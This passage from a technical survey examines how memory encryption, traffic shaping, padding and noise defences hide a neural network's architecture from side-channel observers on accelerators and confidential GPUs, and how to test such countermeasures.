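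MgX avoids most of the extra traffic. The chip calculates the version numbers from the current layer and the number of inputs so far, and each 8-byte MAC covers 1 KB of data. The MACs therefore add 0.8%, which matches the average increase in the simulations. Efficient encryption of this kind leaves a trace almost identical to the unencrypted one. According to *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022), newer Intel server processors use an encryption mode without version numbers, and give up integrity protection to do so.

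A slow encryption engine can distort the trace more. In *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators*, Zuo, Hua and colleagues simulated a GPU with six encryption engines that together processed up to 48 GB/s. They put the bandwidth of a typical GPU memory bus at more than 160 GB/s. Encryption reduced the GPU's instructions per cycle by 45% to 54% during matrix multiplication.

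Two layers that would otherwise load data at 60 and 120 GB/s would both appear at 48 GB/s, so an observer could not distinguish them by rate. But if both originally took the same time, they would now take 1.25 and 2.5 times as long, so the observer could distinguish them by duration instead.

### Oblivious RAM and a cheaper substitute

ORAM adds much more traffic than encryption does. At one byte per weight, VGG-16 fills about 2.2 million blocks of 64 bytes, and the base-2 logarithm of 2.2 million is about 21. If the memory is fast enough, replacing each access with 21 accesses multiplies every layer's traffic by the same factor, so the contrast between layers remains.

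The contrast could disappear on a slower memory. Convolution 6 moves about 2.2 MB if each weight and activation crosses the bus once. ORAM raises that to 46 MB, which takes 115 ms at the VTA prototype's 400 MB/s. Since the arithmetic takes 72 ms, the bus would be busy throughout the layer. The same is true of the other five VGG-16 layers in the earlier table, so an observer would see almost constant traffic, apart from any pauses between layers.

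In that case ORAM would hide the layer boundaries by accident, and it would make the accelerator much slower. Convolution 11 would take about 134 ms instead of 18 ms. A faster memory would bring the variation back, and even with the slow one, the total running time would reveal the total traffic.

Liu and colleagues consider ORAM impractical for neural networks and instead shuffle only a small part of the memory around each layer boundary. The chip moves up to 512 values to new, secretly chosen locations. The shuffle always produces the same visible pattern, so it does not reveal where the values went. They also randomise the memory layout when the program is compiled, and add dummy accesses so that the chip reads and writes every shuffled location once.

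The tests of the defence used simulated traces of four networks with four to eight layers. Without the defence, an attacker with an address trace could narrow the architecture down to between one and eight candidates. All three measures together increased that number by many orders of magnitude. The average overhead was 4.48% with up to 64 values per shuffle and 39.34% with up to 512.

This is good evidence that the defence stops an attacker who solves equations for the exact dimensions of each layer, but much weaker evidence that it stops a bandwidth attack. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can tell a shuffle from ordinary traffic, and the chip shuffles once per layer boundary. The attacker could therefore count the layers by counting shuffles, and locate each boundary to within about 512 accesses.

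For a layer with 589,824 weights, an uncertainty of 512 is less than 0.1%. That uncertainty adds many whole-number solutions to the equations, but an attacker who compares traces with a library of profiled layers could probably ignore it. The equations also leave out the duration of each layer, which the 2018 address-trace attack used to narrow the candidates.

### Whether the traffic depends on the layers, and who can measure it

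Designers of encrypted accelerators also rely on the second premise. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) bases part of its security claim on the fact that memory accesses and timing do not depend on input or weight values, unless the chip uses dynamic pruning. Without such pruning, only the architecture and the compiler's tiling determine the trace.

With dynamic pruning, the chip skips calculations that matter little for the current input, so the traffic also depends on that input. Hua and colleagues measured this variation on ResNet-50 when they tested MgX. In one compressed format, the chip accessed intermediate results between 1.94 and 2.24 million times per image, a difference of 16%. When the chip skipped only whole channels, the difference was less than 2%. Encryption does not hide this variation, so an observer might learn something about the image.

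There is less evidence for the third premise. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the system encrypted its data and addresses, but they describe no encryption engine on their prototype, so the experiment does not show how encryption would change a real trace. The calculations above suggest that the change would be small. The experiment's fast internal counter and many false boundaries are more serious limitations.

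Encryption therefore does not guarantee that the architecture stays secret. Whether a particular observer can recover it still depends mainly on what the observer can measure and how often.

### Accelerators designed for encrypted memory

Most designs for encrypted accelerators aim to protect the weights and the user's data at a low cost. The table compares five of them.

| Design | What it protects | Reported cost | Treatment of the architecture |
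|---|---|---|---|
| MgX | Contents and integrity of data in memory | Less than 1% slower | Public |
| GuardNN | Contents and, optionally, integrity | Up to 3.1% slower with encryption only | Public |
| SEAL | The most important weights | 1.34 to 1.4 times as fast as existing encryption | Attacker already knows it |
| Seculator | Contents and integrity | 16% faster than TNPU, a similar design | Unprotected in the basic version |
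| Liu and colleagues | Addresses near layer boundaries | 4.48% to 39.34% more memory accesses | Secret |

None of the five makes the volume and timing of transfers independent of the layers.

An owner could easily misread some of their security claims, such as GuardNN's claim to protect against memory and timing side channels. That claim is correct only because GuardNN does not treat the architecture as a secret. The untrusted host processor chooses which operations GuardNN runs, so anyone who controls the host can see the layers without measuring anything.

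With MgX, the user sends the network's definition to the accelerator through an encrypted channel, so this step need not reveal the architecture to the host. Hua and colleagues still treat the architecture as public and write that MgX "does not prevent side-channel attacks".

SEAL, the design by Zuo and colleagues, saves time by leaving the least important weights unencrypted. To test it under difficult conditions, they assumed that the attacker had already learned the architecture through a side channel. Their results therefore show how well SEAL protects the weights after the architecture has leaked.

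Shrivastava and Sarangi state that the basic version of Seculator does not protect against model extraction. In their comparison, SEAL, TNPU and GuardNN do not either. An extended version, Seculator+, uses an idea from *NeurObfuscator* and pads each layer with junk data to hide its real size. Shrivastava and Sarangi enlarged a layer for 32 × 32 images to as much as 192 × 192, or 36 times as many points, and measured how much longer the network took to run. They do not report an attack on the padded network, so it is unclear how much of the architecture the padding would hide.

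The reported slowdowns also depend on what each experiment included. GuardNN's 3.1% slowdown was measured on a prototype without integrity checks. In Shrivastava and Sarangi's simulation, GuardNN was 44% slower than an unprotected chip because it fetched a message authentication code from DRAM for every 64-byte block. GuardNN can use larger blocks, but Shrivastava and Sarangi found this impractical for modern networks, whose layers read the data in different orders.

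### Confidential GPUs

A confidential GPU does not necessarily encrypt its own memory. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) independently pieced together the design of NVIDIA's H100 by intercepting messages between its software and hardware, because NVIDIA publishes only high-level overviews and keeps most components closed. Traffic between the processor and the GPU is encrypted, but the GPU needs its code and data in plaintext in its own memory while it runs.

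Other sources disagree about some of the details:

| | H100 (Hopper generation) | B100 and B200 (Blackwell generation) |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe link to the processor | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Disputed | Encrypted |
| On-package memory (HBM) | Probably not encrypted | Disputed |

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 protects neither HBM nor NVLink, and that the B100 encrypts both. No cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. *CloakLM* (2026) describes NVLink as encrypted without distinguishing between the generations. It also reports that neither generation encrypts HBM, because this would slow every memory access, and that both only restrict who can read it.

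Asad and Grunseid, who tested eight B200s, write in their introduction that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of encrypted boundaries omits HBM. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* adds to the confusion by listing memory encryption among Hopper's features. An owner who needs encrypted HBM to protect the weights should ask NVIDIA to state in writing whether the exact GPU model provides it.

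Whether the HBM is encrypted matters less for the architecture, because encryption would leave the amount of traffic about the same. An attacker with a probe would also have to open the chip's package. Gu and colleagues exclude this from their threat model because it would probably destroy the chip.

They also mention earlier attacks that reconstructed models by snooping on memory and PCIe buses, and write that encryption makes such attacks "more challenging". This caution seems right, since they did not test whether the volume and timing of the encrypted traffic still reveal a model. *When Agents Handle Secrets* also treats resistance to side channels as a separate goal from keeping the model confidential.

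Confidential mode makes the traffic harder to measure. It disables the performance counters and, according to Asad and Grunseid, also restricts precise GPU timers to prevent timing attacks. These restrictions work against the argument's third premise, but the traffic itself still depends on the layers.

Some of that traffic may remain measurable on the PCIe link. When Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the processor, the decryption software handled 8.44 GiB, only 2% more. They also found that the encrypted link carries about 10 GB/s. If a server kept the weights of the 32-block transformer from the earlier example in main memory, each 403 MB block would take about 40 ms to cross the link. Loading it from HBM is 200 times faster, so even a slow measurement of the link could distinguish the blocks. The owner can avoid this by keeping all the weights in HBM after loading the model.

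Encryption may even make the boundaries between operations easier to see. In confidential mode, the processor encrypts every command it sends to the GPU, which adds at least 12 microseconds to each kernel launch. Asad and Grunseid measured this on a simplified 36-layer transformer that launches about 181 kernels per step, five for each layer and one at the end. A step took 2,644 microseconds in normal mode and 6,358 in confidential mode, a difference of about 21 microseconds per kernel.

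If the GPU waits during this extra time, its memory traffic pauses between matrices. A radio receiver near the machine might detect these pauses, because encrypted memory still emits a signal. Asad and Grunseid did not measure memory traffic, so this is only a possibility. They found that recording the whole step as a CUDA graph, which the processor starts with a single command, reduced the time in confidential mode to 2,589 microseconds. Using a graph would also remove most of the pauses.

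## Choosing a countermeasure

Encryption is not enough to hide an architecture because it leaves the amount and timing of memory transfers almost unchanged. Restricting access to counters and separating tenants make the traffic harder to measure, usually with little overhead. If an observer can still measure it, the owner can use the same tiles for every layer, send data at a constant rate, or add random noise.

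### The same tiles for every layer

Banerjee and colleagues suggest switching off the compiler's search for the fastest tiles and using one tile size for the whole model. If every tile contains the same amount of data and takes the same time to process, the transfer rate stays constant.

If every tile on the VTA prototype covers 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 14 × 14 output positions, with 3 × 3 filters, the chip loads 36,864 weights and a 16 × 16 patch of each input channel per tile, or 53,248 bytes in total. The arithmetic for each tile takes 0.28 ms. Convolution 2 of VGG-16 would then consist of 256 identical tiles and convolution 11 of 64, and the chip would read data at 189 MB/s during both. When the chip loaded each weight only once, it read weights at an average of 0.5 MB/s during convolution 2 and 131 MB/s during convolution 11.

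The writes could still reveal the difference. Convolution 2 has 64 input channels, so the chip finishes a piece of the output after every tile. Convolution 11 has 512, so the chip has to add up the results of eight tiles before it can write anything. An observer who sees the writes could therefore work out the number of input channels.

Other layer types do not fit this tile. A fully connected layer uses each weight at one position instead of 196. Filling the other 195 positions with dummy work would raise the arithmetic time of VGG-16's first fully connected layer from 4 ms to 787 ms. A pooling layer has no weights to load, so it would leave a gap in the weight traffic.

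To estimate how much giving up the best tiles slows a model, Banerjee and colleagues ran each of their six models with 800 tile configurations. On average, the median configuration took about 1.2 times as long as the fastest, and some took 1.6 to 2.0 times as long. In the paper's introduction, they report a 1.6-fold increase in overhead for the software defence.

These figures are only a rough guide to the overhead of uniform tiles. *SESAME* describes the 800 configurations as combinations of tiles across layers, so most of them probably used different tiles for different layers. Banerjee and colleagues did not attack a model with uniform tiles, so there is no direct evidence of how much this defence hides.

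### Sending data at a constant rate

Traffic shaping lets the compiler keep different tiles for different layers but hides them behind a fixed pattern of transfers. The shaper in *SESAME* sits between the accelerator and its memory and works as follows:

1. The compiler pads the weights and activations so that every load is a whole number of equal bursts.
2. The DMA engine splits each load into these bursts and puts them in a queue.
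3. Whenever a timer expires, the shaper sends the next burst in the queue.
4. If the queue is empty, it sends a dummy request instead.
5. If the queue is full, the accelerator has to wait before requesting more data.

Suppose the bursts are 256 bytes long and the chosen rate is 200 MB/s, so the shaper sends one every 1.28 microseconds. If convolution 6 of VGG-16 loads a tile of 18,432 bytes every 2.26 ms, it needs 72 bursts per tile. The shaper sends about 1,764 bursts in that time, of which about 1,692 are dummies. The observer sees the same steady traffic whether or not the chip is loading a tile.

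Dummy requests must look like real ones but do no harm. The shaper directs them to the tenant's own memory range, so they cannot read another tenant's data. Writes go through a similar shaper, and Banerjee and colleagues propose an encrypted flag to distinguish real writes from dummy ones.

Equal spacing is not quite enough, because DRAM response times can also vary. DRAM consists of banks, and a request has to wait if its bank is busy with another row of data. *SESAME* (Banerjee et al.) has the compiler arrange the data so that no burst crosses a row boundary and successive loads do not compete for the same bank.

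The rest of *SESAME* protects customers who share the accelerator. Each customer gets private instruction queues, a separate part of the on-chip memory and its own multipliers. The chip checks every access to this memory and clears private data before another customer can use the space. The design also includes arithmetic instructions that always take the same time, although the prototype did not need them because its arithmetic units already ran in constant time.

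The owner tells the compiler whether the model, the user's input or both are private, and the compiler turns on only the necessary protections. For instance, a public model with private inputs does not need shaping. On the prototype, the shaper increased register use by about 30%, but logic and block memory use by only about 5% each.

Even with a constant transfer rate, an observer can measure how long the whole inference takes if the shaper stops when the inference ends. That duration may be enough to identify a model from a short list. *SESAME* therefore lets the owner run the accelerator for a fixed time or in fixed increments. If five candidate models take between 300 and 900 ms, padding every inference to 900 ms hides which one is running, but the fastest model then takes three times as long.

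The choice of rate can also reveal something about a model if its owner picks the best rate for it. A provider can limit this leak by offering only a few rates. With four options, the choice reveals at most two bits.

### Wasted bandwidth or delay

A low rate delays layers that need a lot of data, while a high rate wastes bandwidth on dummy data during all the others. The table shows this trade-off for three layers of VGG-16 on the prototype, counting only weights and assuming that loading and arithmetic overlap perfectly.

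| | 100 MB/s | 200 MB/s | 400 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 9: time | 72 ms | 72 ms | 72 ms |
| Convolution 9: dummy traffic | 67% | 84% | 92% |
| Convolution 11: time | 24 ms | 18 ms | 18 ms |
| Convolution 11: dummy traffic | 0% | 35% | 67% |
| First fully connected layer: time | 1,028 ms | 514 ms | 257 ms |
| First fully connected layer: dummy traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total time | 1,123 ms | 604 ms | 347 ms |
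| Total dummy traffic | 4.9 MB | 13.3 MB | 31.4 MB |

At 400 MB/s, the shaper adds no delay in this calculation, but it uses the prototype's entire memory bandwidth, leaving none for other programs. That may be acceptable on a dedicated machine, but the provider of a shared one would probably prefer a lower rate.

The compiler can reduce the overhead by choosing new tiles to suit the fixed rate. Loading the same weights several times normally wastes bandwidth, but it adds no traffic when the reloads replace dummy transfers that the shaper would otherwise have sent. The compiler can therefore use tiles that reload more data in layers with spare bandwidth, and focus on reducing traffic in layers that have to wait for data.

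With retuned tiles and a rate of 200 MB/s, Banerjee and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 14.6% across the six networks and 19.3% in the worst case. In the simple model, none of VGG-16's convolutions would slow down, because none reads more than about 140 MB/s. But real tiles arrive in bursts, so the arithmetic units may have to wait for a tile even when the average rate is high enough. The ResNets also have layers with 7 × 7 images that would take 11.8 ms to load instead of 5.9 ms.

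The published slowdown may be too low for a network with large fully connected layers. The minimum times for all 16 layers of VGG-16 add up to 908 ms at 400 MB/s and 1,217 ms at 200 MB/s, a 34% increase. The published figure is lower either because the fully connected layers ran elsewhere in the experiment, or because the convolutions took so much longer than their minimum times that the extra loading time was a smaller share of the total. An owner should measure the slowdown on the complete model.

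*SESAME* reports the combined cost of shaping, encryption and clearing private data, compared with an unprotected accelerator:

| | With the QARMA-128 cipher | With the AES-128 cipher |
|---|---|---|
| One customer at a time | 3.77% to 25.81% | 4.92% to 34.87% |
| Four customers sharing the chip | 3.31% to 12.78% | 4.86% to 16.73% |

The abstract and introduction give slightly different ranges, with maximums of 34.87% and 29.2%. The ranges cover different networks and choices of what to protect, so the lowest figures probably come from runs without shaping. The prototype imitated encryption by adding a delay of 10 nanoseconds (QARMA-128) or 20 nanoseconds (AES-128) to each 16-byte access.

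Sharing the chip does not reduce the overhead of protection in absolute terms. Each of the four customers has a quarter of the memory bandwidth and multipliers, so the unprotected version is already slow. The shaper also adds less delay to layers that were already waiting for memory.

### Shapers for general-purpose processors

Before these accelerator designs, *Camouflage* (2017) shaped memory traffic to prevent timing attacks on ordinary processors. These processors run programs whose memory needs are hard to predict, so a general-purpose shaper has to adapt while the program runs. The compiled program determines a neural network's loads, so *SESAME* can set the rate in advance and use simpler hardware. Banerjee and colleagues also consider their design more secure, because *Camouflage* assumes that attackers can observe only coarse signals.

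*DAGguise* (Deutsch, Yang and colleagues, 2022) is designed to avoid reserving a fixed share of bandwidth for each program. Its shaper makes requests follow a fixed graph, in which a request may have to wait for earlier ones to finish. The whole pattern slows down when the memory is busy and speeds up when it is idle. According to the abstract, *DAGguise* protects fully against memory timing attacks without the long profiling that some earlier designs require.

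*Revisiting Main Memory-Based Covert and Side Channel Attacks* (2024) points out that *DAGguise* does not stop attacks based on DRAM's row buffer, which holds the most recently used row and makes further reads from it faster. *DAGguise* also requires the memory to close each row after use. This could slow an accelerator, which reads weights in long sequences and benefits from keeping a row open.

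*Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) demonstrates another timing channel, created by defences against RowHammer, an attack that corrupts data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory rows. These defences cause delays that a spy program can measure. Neither *Camouflage* nor *DAGguise* stops this leak in its current form, although the paper suggests that both could be adapted to do so.

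A memory chip with its own logic can help with shaping. *InvisiMem* (2017), one of the address-encryption designs mentioned earlier, sends packets between processor and memory at a constant rate. The memory can recognise and discard encrypted dummy packets, while someone probing the bus sees only a steady stream.

### How an attacker removes random noise

Adding random dummy transfers seems cheaper than keeping the traffic constant. The weakness of this approach is that an attacker can often run the same model many times. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe the usual defences with the formula

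*Y* = *X* + *N*

where *X* is the real quantity, such as the number of bytes a layer transfers, *N* is the noise and *Y* is what the attacker observes. *X* is the same at every inference, but *N* changes. If the noise in each run is independent, the error in the average of *n* observations is about

*σ*/√*n*

where *σ* is the noise's standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 10,000 bytes, 10,000 runs reduce the error to about 100 bytes. Convolution 6 of VGG-16 has 589,824 bytes of weights, so the attacker would know its size to within about 0.02%.

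Shrivastava and Sarangi combine three attacks. One of them, the statistical attack, averages many runs, or looks for the smallest observation if the noise is sometimes zero. It can also exploit dummy accesses that behave differently from real ones. In a small version of VGG-16's first layer, a shuffling defence added 784 dummy writes to 1,568 real ones. The next layer never read the dummy data, so an attacker with an address trace could ignore the dummy writes.

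Averaging does not remove noise with an unknown average. If a chip adds 22,400 bytes per layer on average, the attacker's estimate will be 22,400 bytes too high however many runs they record. But if every chip uses the same hidden constant, an employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Shrivastava and Sarangi call the use of leaked constants a **Kerckhoffs attack**, after the principle that a system should remain secure even if everyone knows everything about its design except the key.

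A **side-information attack** uses existing knowledge of similar networks. Suppose the attacker wants to measure a layer's input and assumes the image is 14, 28, 56, 112 or 224 points wide, with a multiple of 64 channels. The input size must then be a multiple of 12,544 bytes. With the same noise as before, 25 runs reduce the error to 2,000 bytes, which is nearly always enough to find the right multiple. The attacker still has to determine the shape, since 56 × 56 points with 256 channels take up as many bytes as 112 × 112 points with 64.

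Shrivastava and Sarangi report that these attacks broke six earlier defences in at most 60,000 runs, which they estimate would take 8 to 10 hours on a real chip. A service that limited each customer to 1,000 inferences a day would extend the attack to up to 60 days, but someone with a stolen edge device would not face that limit.

The claim is limited because two of the six defences, SEAL and NPUFort, encrypt selected data and are not mainly meant to hide layer dimensions, and none of the six uses constant-rate shaping. Averaging a constant trace leaves it unchanged, so this argument against noise does not apply to such shaping.

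*DNNCloak* (Che and Wang, 2022), another of the six, divides each layer into smaller ones, keeps a random part of the results on the chip and adds dummy accesses. With an average of 32 divisions per layer, the number of possible architectures for AlexNet rises from 24 to 1.28 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Shrivastava and Sarangi found that an attacker can recognise some of the dummy writes because they leave the stored values unchanged. This method should fail against counter-mode encryption, which changes the stored data at every write, so the protection can depend on the encryption mode.

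*DNNCloak* also uses a limited form of traffic shaping. Che and Wang measured 95 accesses per millisecond in convolutional layers and 32 in pooling layers, and added dummy accesses to make the two rates equal. In simulation, their techniques for hiding the architecture increased memory time to 1.26 times that of an unprotected system. Removing the least important weights reduced it to 0.86 times, but an unprotected system could save time that way too.

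### Multiplying instead of adding

*NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi's own design, compresses the data so that the attacker observes

*Y* = *CX* + *N*

where *C* is the fraction of the original size that remains after compression. The value of *C* differs between layers and depends on the model and its input, so the manufacturer does not know it and cannot leak it. The settings for *N* are part of each model's secret key, which means that the owner can change them.

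Suppose an attacker removes *N* completely and finds that a layer transfers 100,000 bytes. Shrivastava and Sarangi found compression ratios between 1.5 and 40 in comparable networks, so the original size could be from 150,000 to 4 million bytes. Observing more runs does not narrow this range if the ratio stays the same.

*NeuroPlug* packs the compressed tiles into bins of equal size (60 kB in the simulation) and leaves a random amount of space empty. Each bin takes the same time to process. The accelerator moves through the tiles in a fixed sequence and reads and writes each layer's activations only once, which hides how often it reuses them. Because the attacker may have chosen the input, the first layer also contains extra dummy data.

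For VGG-16, this increased the number of architectures an attacker would have to consider to about 10<sup>70</sup>, compared with 10<sup>26</sup> for additive noise of the same strength. An attacker who knew more about compression in similar networks would have fewer to consider in either case.

Statistical tests suggest that *NeuroPlug* leaks clearly less information about the secret layer dimensions than *DNNCloak*, but still leaks some. The mutual information between the memory traffic and the dimensions, which measures how much one reveals about the other, was 0.436 with *NeuroPlug* and 0.846 with *DNNCloak*, compared with 0.234 for random data. An observer can also see that a network has connections that skip layers, although it should be difficult to tell where they start.

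*NeuroPlug* defends against an attacker who can see memory addresses, which is harder than hiding a bandwidth trace. Its equal bins and equal processing times should also make the bandwidth more regular, but Shrivastava and Sarangi did not test the design against an attacker who has only a bandwidth trace. Because *NeuroPlug* compresses data, an owner who promises to keep users' inputs private would also have to check whether the traffic reveals anything about those inputs.

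In simulations of three image classifiers, *NeuroPlug* was about 15% faster than *DNNCloak*, mainly because compression reduced the memory traffic. The additional hardware took up 1.58 mm², or 29% of the area of the 5.5 mm² accelerator that Shrivastava and Sarangi used for comparison.

### Learned delays

Noise can hide a signal more effectively if it responds to that signal. In *Defensive ML*, Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to choose how long a memory controller should delay each piece of data, based on the last 32 response times. They trained it against a second network that tried to recover the secret from the delayed signal.

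The attacker tried to guess one secret bit at a time from two cryptographic programs, using memory contention. The table compares the learned delays with padding every access to the same length.

| | Learned delays | Constant padding |
|---|---|---|
| Average added delay | 43 cycles | 88 cycles |
| Slowdown of memory-intensive programs, simulated | 8% | 17% |
| Best attacker's accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | 53.2% | 50% |

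The remaining 3.2 percentage points could matter for a neural network that runs thousands of times. If the attacker's errors were independent between runs, taking the most common answer from about 2,200 runs would give the right bit more than 99% of the time. Nam and colleagues did not test this attack. Constant padding would not be vulnerable to it.

The learned delays also worked poorly when the network had to protect a program it was not trained on. When Nam and colleagues trained the network on the EdDSA signature algorithm and used it to protect RSA, the attacker's accuracy rose to 66.1%. A model owner would probably have to train the defence for each architecture, and the experiment does not show whether it would hide layers. Delays also do not change the total number of bytes a counter records for a layer.

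### Matching the defence to the observer

Which defence to use depends mainly on what the observer can measure. The table lists the simplest suitable one for each case.

| Observer | Defence | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user who can read counters or sensors | Restrict access to them | Current products |
| Operator who can read counters | Confidential mode that blocks counters in hardware | Some current products |
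| The same, on a chip without such a mode | Constant-rate shaping built into the accelerator | Research prototype |
| Another tenant who measures contention | Separate memory controllers or a dedicated machine | Current products |
| The same, on a chip with one shared memory | Constant-rate shaping | Research prototype |
| Someone with a bus probe who sees addresses | *NeuroPlug*, or address encryption with constant-rate shaping | Simulations and research prototypes |
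| Someone with a bus probe who sees no addresses | Constant-rate shaping | Research prototype |
| Someone with a radio receiver | Distance and shielding | Available now |
| Customer who measures only response time | Fixed response times | Possible in software |

Constant-rate shaping leaves the activity of the arithmetic units unchanged, so it is not a substitute for shielding. *SESAME* explicitly excludes from its scope any leaks through power, temperature and electromagnetic emissions.

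The published traffic shapers for accelerators are research designs, so an owner who needs shaping should ask the chip's manufacturer whether the memory interface can send dummy requests at a fixed rate. Adding dummy requests in software is difficult because the accelerator's own loads would still arrive in bursts.

*CloakLM* is a software defence for ordinary GPUs. It fills unused capacity on the PCIe link with dummy transfers and changes the order in which it loads the layers. In tests with language models on NVIDIA L40S GPUs, this caused no measurable delay during inference. But *CloakLM* is designed to protect the weights and assumes that the attacker may already know the architecture. Its dummy transfers also leave the traffic between the GPU and its own memory unchanged.

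Uniform tiles are easier to try, since they require only a compiler that lets the owner set the tile size. They are a reasonable stopgap for a network of mostly similar convolutions, because few layers need dummy work. For a network with large fully connected layers, it would probably be cheaper to move the model to a machine where nobody else can measure the traffic.

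## Testing whether the countermeasure works

A countermeasure works if an attack that succeeds without it fails with it, even after the attacker has adapted. An owner can test this on the chip that will run the model:

1. Write down what the observer can measure, how often, over how many inferences, and whether they can choose the inputs. List the properties that should stay secret.
2. Record traces without protection and run the attack on them. If it fails here, a later failure is no evidence that the countermeasure works.
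3. Switch on the protection and record again at the point where the observer would measure. On a chip with a traffic shaper, this is between the shaper and the memory. Include instruction fetches, which also cross the memory bus.
4. Train the attack again on protected traces, and test it on runs that were not in the training data. For reconstruction, test it on architectures that were not in the training data either.
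5. Compare the result with guessing, and with an attack that knows only how long the inference took.
6. Give the attack the average of 10, 100, 1,000 and more runs, up to the number the observer could collect. If its accuracy rises, the traces leak, even if a single run reveals almost nothing.
7. Repeat the test after any change to the compiler, driver or model.

### Training the attack on protected traces

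An attack trained only on unprotected traces can make a weak countermeasure look strong. *NeurObfuscator*, for example, runs an attack on each candidate disguise for a network and favours those that cause many errors, so the same attack is almost certain to do badly on the disguised network.

*NeuroUnlock* measures the attacker's mistakes with the layer error rate, which is the number of edits needed to correct the attacker's answer divided by the true number of layers. On 200 randomly generated networks with this disguise, an attack trained on undisguised networks had an error rate of 0.62. Adding a translation program trained on pairs of disguised and original networks cut the rate to 0.20. On well-known networks such as VGG-11 and ResNet-20, the average rate fell from 0.64 to 0.31.

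A disguise that chose its changes at random was more effective against retraining, which cut the error rate on random networks only from 0.74 to 0.60. However, the disguise doubled the running time of the well-known networks.

*NeuroUnlock* treats an error rate close to or above 1 as safe. But an attacker who returns an empty list of layers scores exactly 1, and one who always guesses the same typical network might score much lower. The owner should therefore compare the attack's error rate with that of such a fixed guess.

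The owner should also try more than one kind of classifier. Research on web browsing, where an eavesdropper tries to recognise a page from the size and timing of encrypted packets, shows why. In *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You*, Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012) tested nine countermeasures against seven classifiers, all trained on protected traffic. With 128 possible pages and the most effective countermeasure, one classifier was right 3% of the time and another 82%. A test with only the weaker classifier would have suggested that the countermeasure worked.

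### The published test of traffic shaping

In *SESAME*, Banerjee and colleagues tested constant-rate shaping on the six networks from their bandwidth attack. Their detector could no longer look for the end of a write, because the shaped write channel is always busy. Instead, they gave it the durations of all possible layers, measured in advance, so that it could list the moments when a layer might have ended and compare the traffic before and after each one.

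As in the unprotected test, they measured precision (the share of reported boundaries that are real) with the detector set to find every real boundary. The last column is calculated from the published precision.

| Network | Real boundaries | Precision without shaping | Precision with shaping | Boundaries reported with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4 | 1 | 0.03 | about 130 |
| VGG-11 | 6 | 1 | 0.01 | about 600 |
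| VGG-16 | 11 | 1 | 0.00011 | about 100,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 23 | 0.64 | No usable result | |
| ResNet-34 | 36 | 0.72 | No usable result | |
| ResNet-50 | 52 | 0.33 | No usable result | |

On the ResNets, the detector still missed at least one boundary even when its false reports outnumbered the real ones by more than 10,000 to one. The detector was unreliable on ResNet-50 even without shaping, so its failure there is weaker evidence that shaping works than its failure on VGG-16.

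The VGG-16 result is close to what an attacker could achieve without looking at the traffic. The trace contains at least 150,000 readings, so an attacker who reported a boundary at every reading would find all 11 boundaries with a precision of at most 0.00007.

The result for AlexNet is less clear. Its trace has at least 6,000 readings, so reporting every one would give a precision of at most 0.0007. The detector's precision was 0.03, about 45 times better. This advantage may come entirely from the list of layer durations, since a network with only five layers leaves fewer possible end times. The researchers could have tested this by running the same detector on an artificial, perfectly constant trace. If the precision had stayed at 0.03, the shaped traffic would have given the detector no useful information.

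Banerjee and colleagues say that so many false positives make reconstruction infeasible. This is convincing for VGG-16 but less so for AlexNet, where there are about 12 million ways to choose four boundaries from roughly 130 candidates. A computer could check each combination for consistent durations and channel numbers, though the paper does not show how many would pass.

Another figure suggests that some information may have remained in the VGG-16 test. One setting found only the eight "easy" boundaries, where the unshaped traffic differs between the two layers, with a precision of 0.0027. This implies about 3,000 reported boundaries, compared with 100,000 when the other three were also found. If the trace were perfectly constant, the eight should be no easier to find than the others, unless the list of durations favoured them.

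The test of the layer classifiers is more reassuring. *SESAME* reports that, on shaped traces, they were about as accurate as a classifier that knew only each layer's duration. Shaping therefore seems to have removed the extra information they got from bandwidth. But duration alone was enough to identify most layers, so the defence depends on hiding the boundaries between them.

These results are good evidence that shaping defeats this attack on this prototype. They do not establish that shaping would defeat other attacks, because the researchers tested only their own detector and classifiers. Neither paper states the shaping rate used in this test. The 2021 paper reports the slowdown at 200 MB/s, and *SESAME* reports it at 400 MB/s.

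### What the total time still reveals

A constant trace still has a length. At 200 MB/s, reading VGG-16's 138 million 8-bit weights once takes at least 0.69 seconds:

138 million bytes ÷ 200 million bytes per second = 0.69 s

ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, which take 0.13 seconds to transfer. An observer with an ordinary clock can therefore tell it apart from a model with a different transfer time, unless the chip also pads the end time. Counting bytes would reveal the same difference, since the total volume is the rate multiplied by the time.

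This idealised calculation ignores activations, arithmetic and pauses, and assumes that the chip loads each weight exactly once. With arithmetic included, VGG-16 would take at least 1.2 seconds. The published shaping test did not measure this difference, because the VGG-16 traces left out the fully connected layers.

The same calculation gives 0.31 seconds for AlexNet (61 million weights), 0.66 for VGG-11 (133 million), 0.06 for ResNet-18 (11.7 million) and 0.11 for ResNet-34 (21.8 million). The smallest gap, between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, is 19 milliseconds.

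Dyer and colleagues found a similar weakness in web traffic. They sent packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals and filled the gaps with dummy packets. When this failed to hide the total time and volume, an attacker could still pick the correct page out of 128 candidates 27% of the time. Extending the transmissions could reduce that to 5% but required more than five times the original traffic.

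An owner can calculate how much padding is enough without choosing a particular classifier. *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2014) describes an ideal attacker who can distinguish any two web pages unless they produce exactly the same traffic. No real attack can do better, so the ideal attacker's success rate is an upper limit for all attacks, including those not yet invented.

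For a perfectly constant trace, the only difference between models is the duration. If the models are equally common and each always takes the same time, then

highest possible success rate = number of different durations ÷ number of models

The table shows the result of applying this to the six networks. A slot is a fixed increment of running time, and each inference takes a whole number of slots. With 0.25-second slots, an inference that needs 0.31 seconds takes 0.50 seconds.

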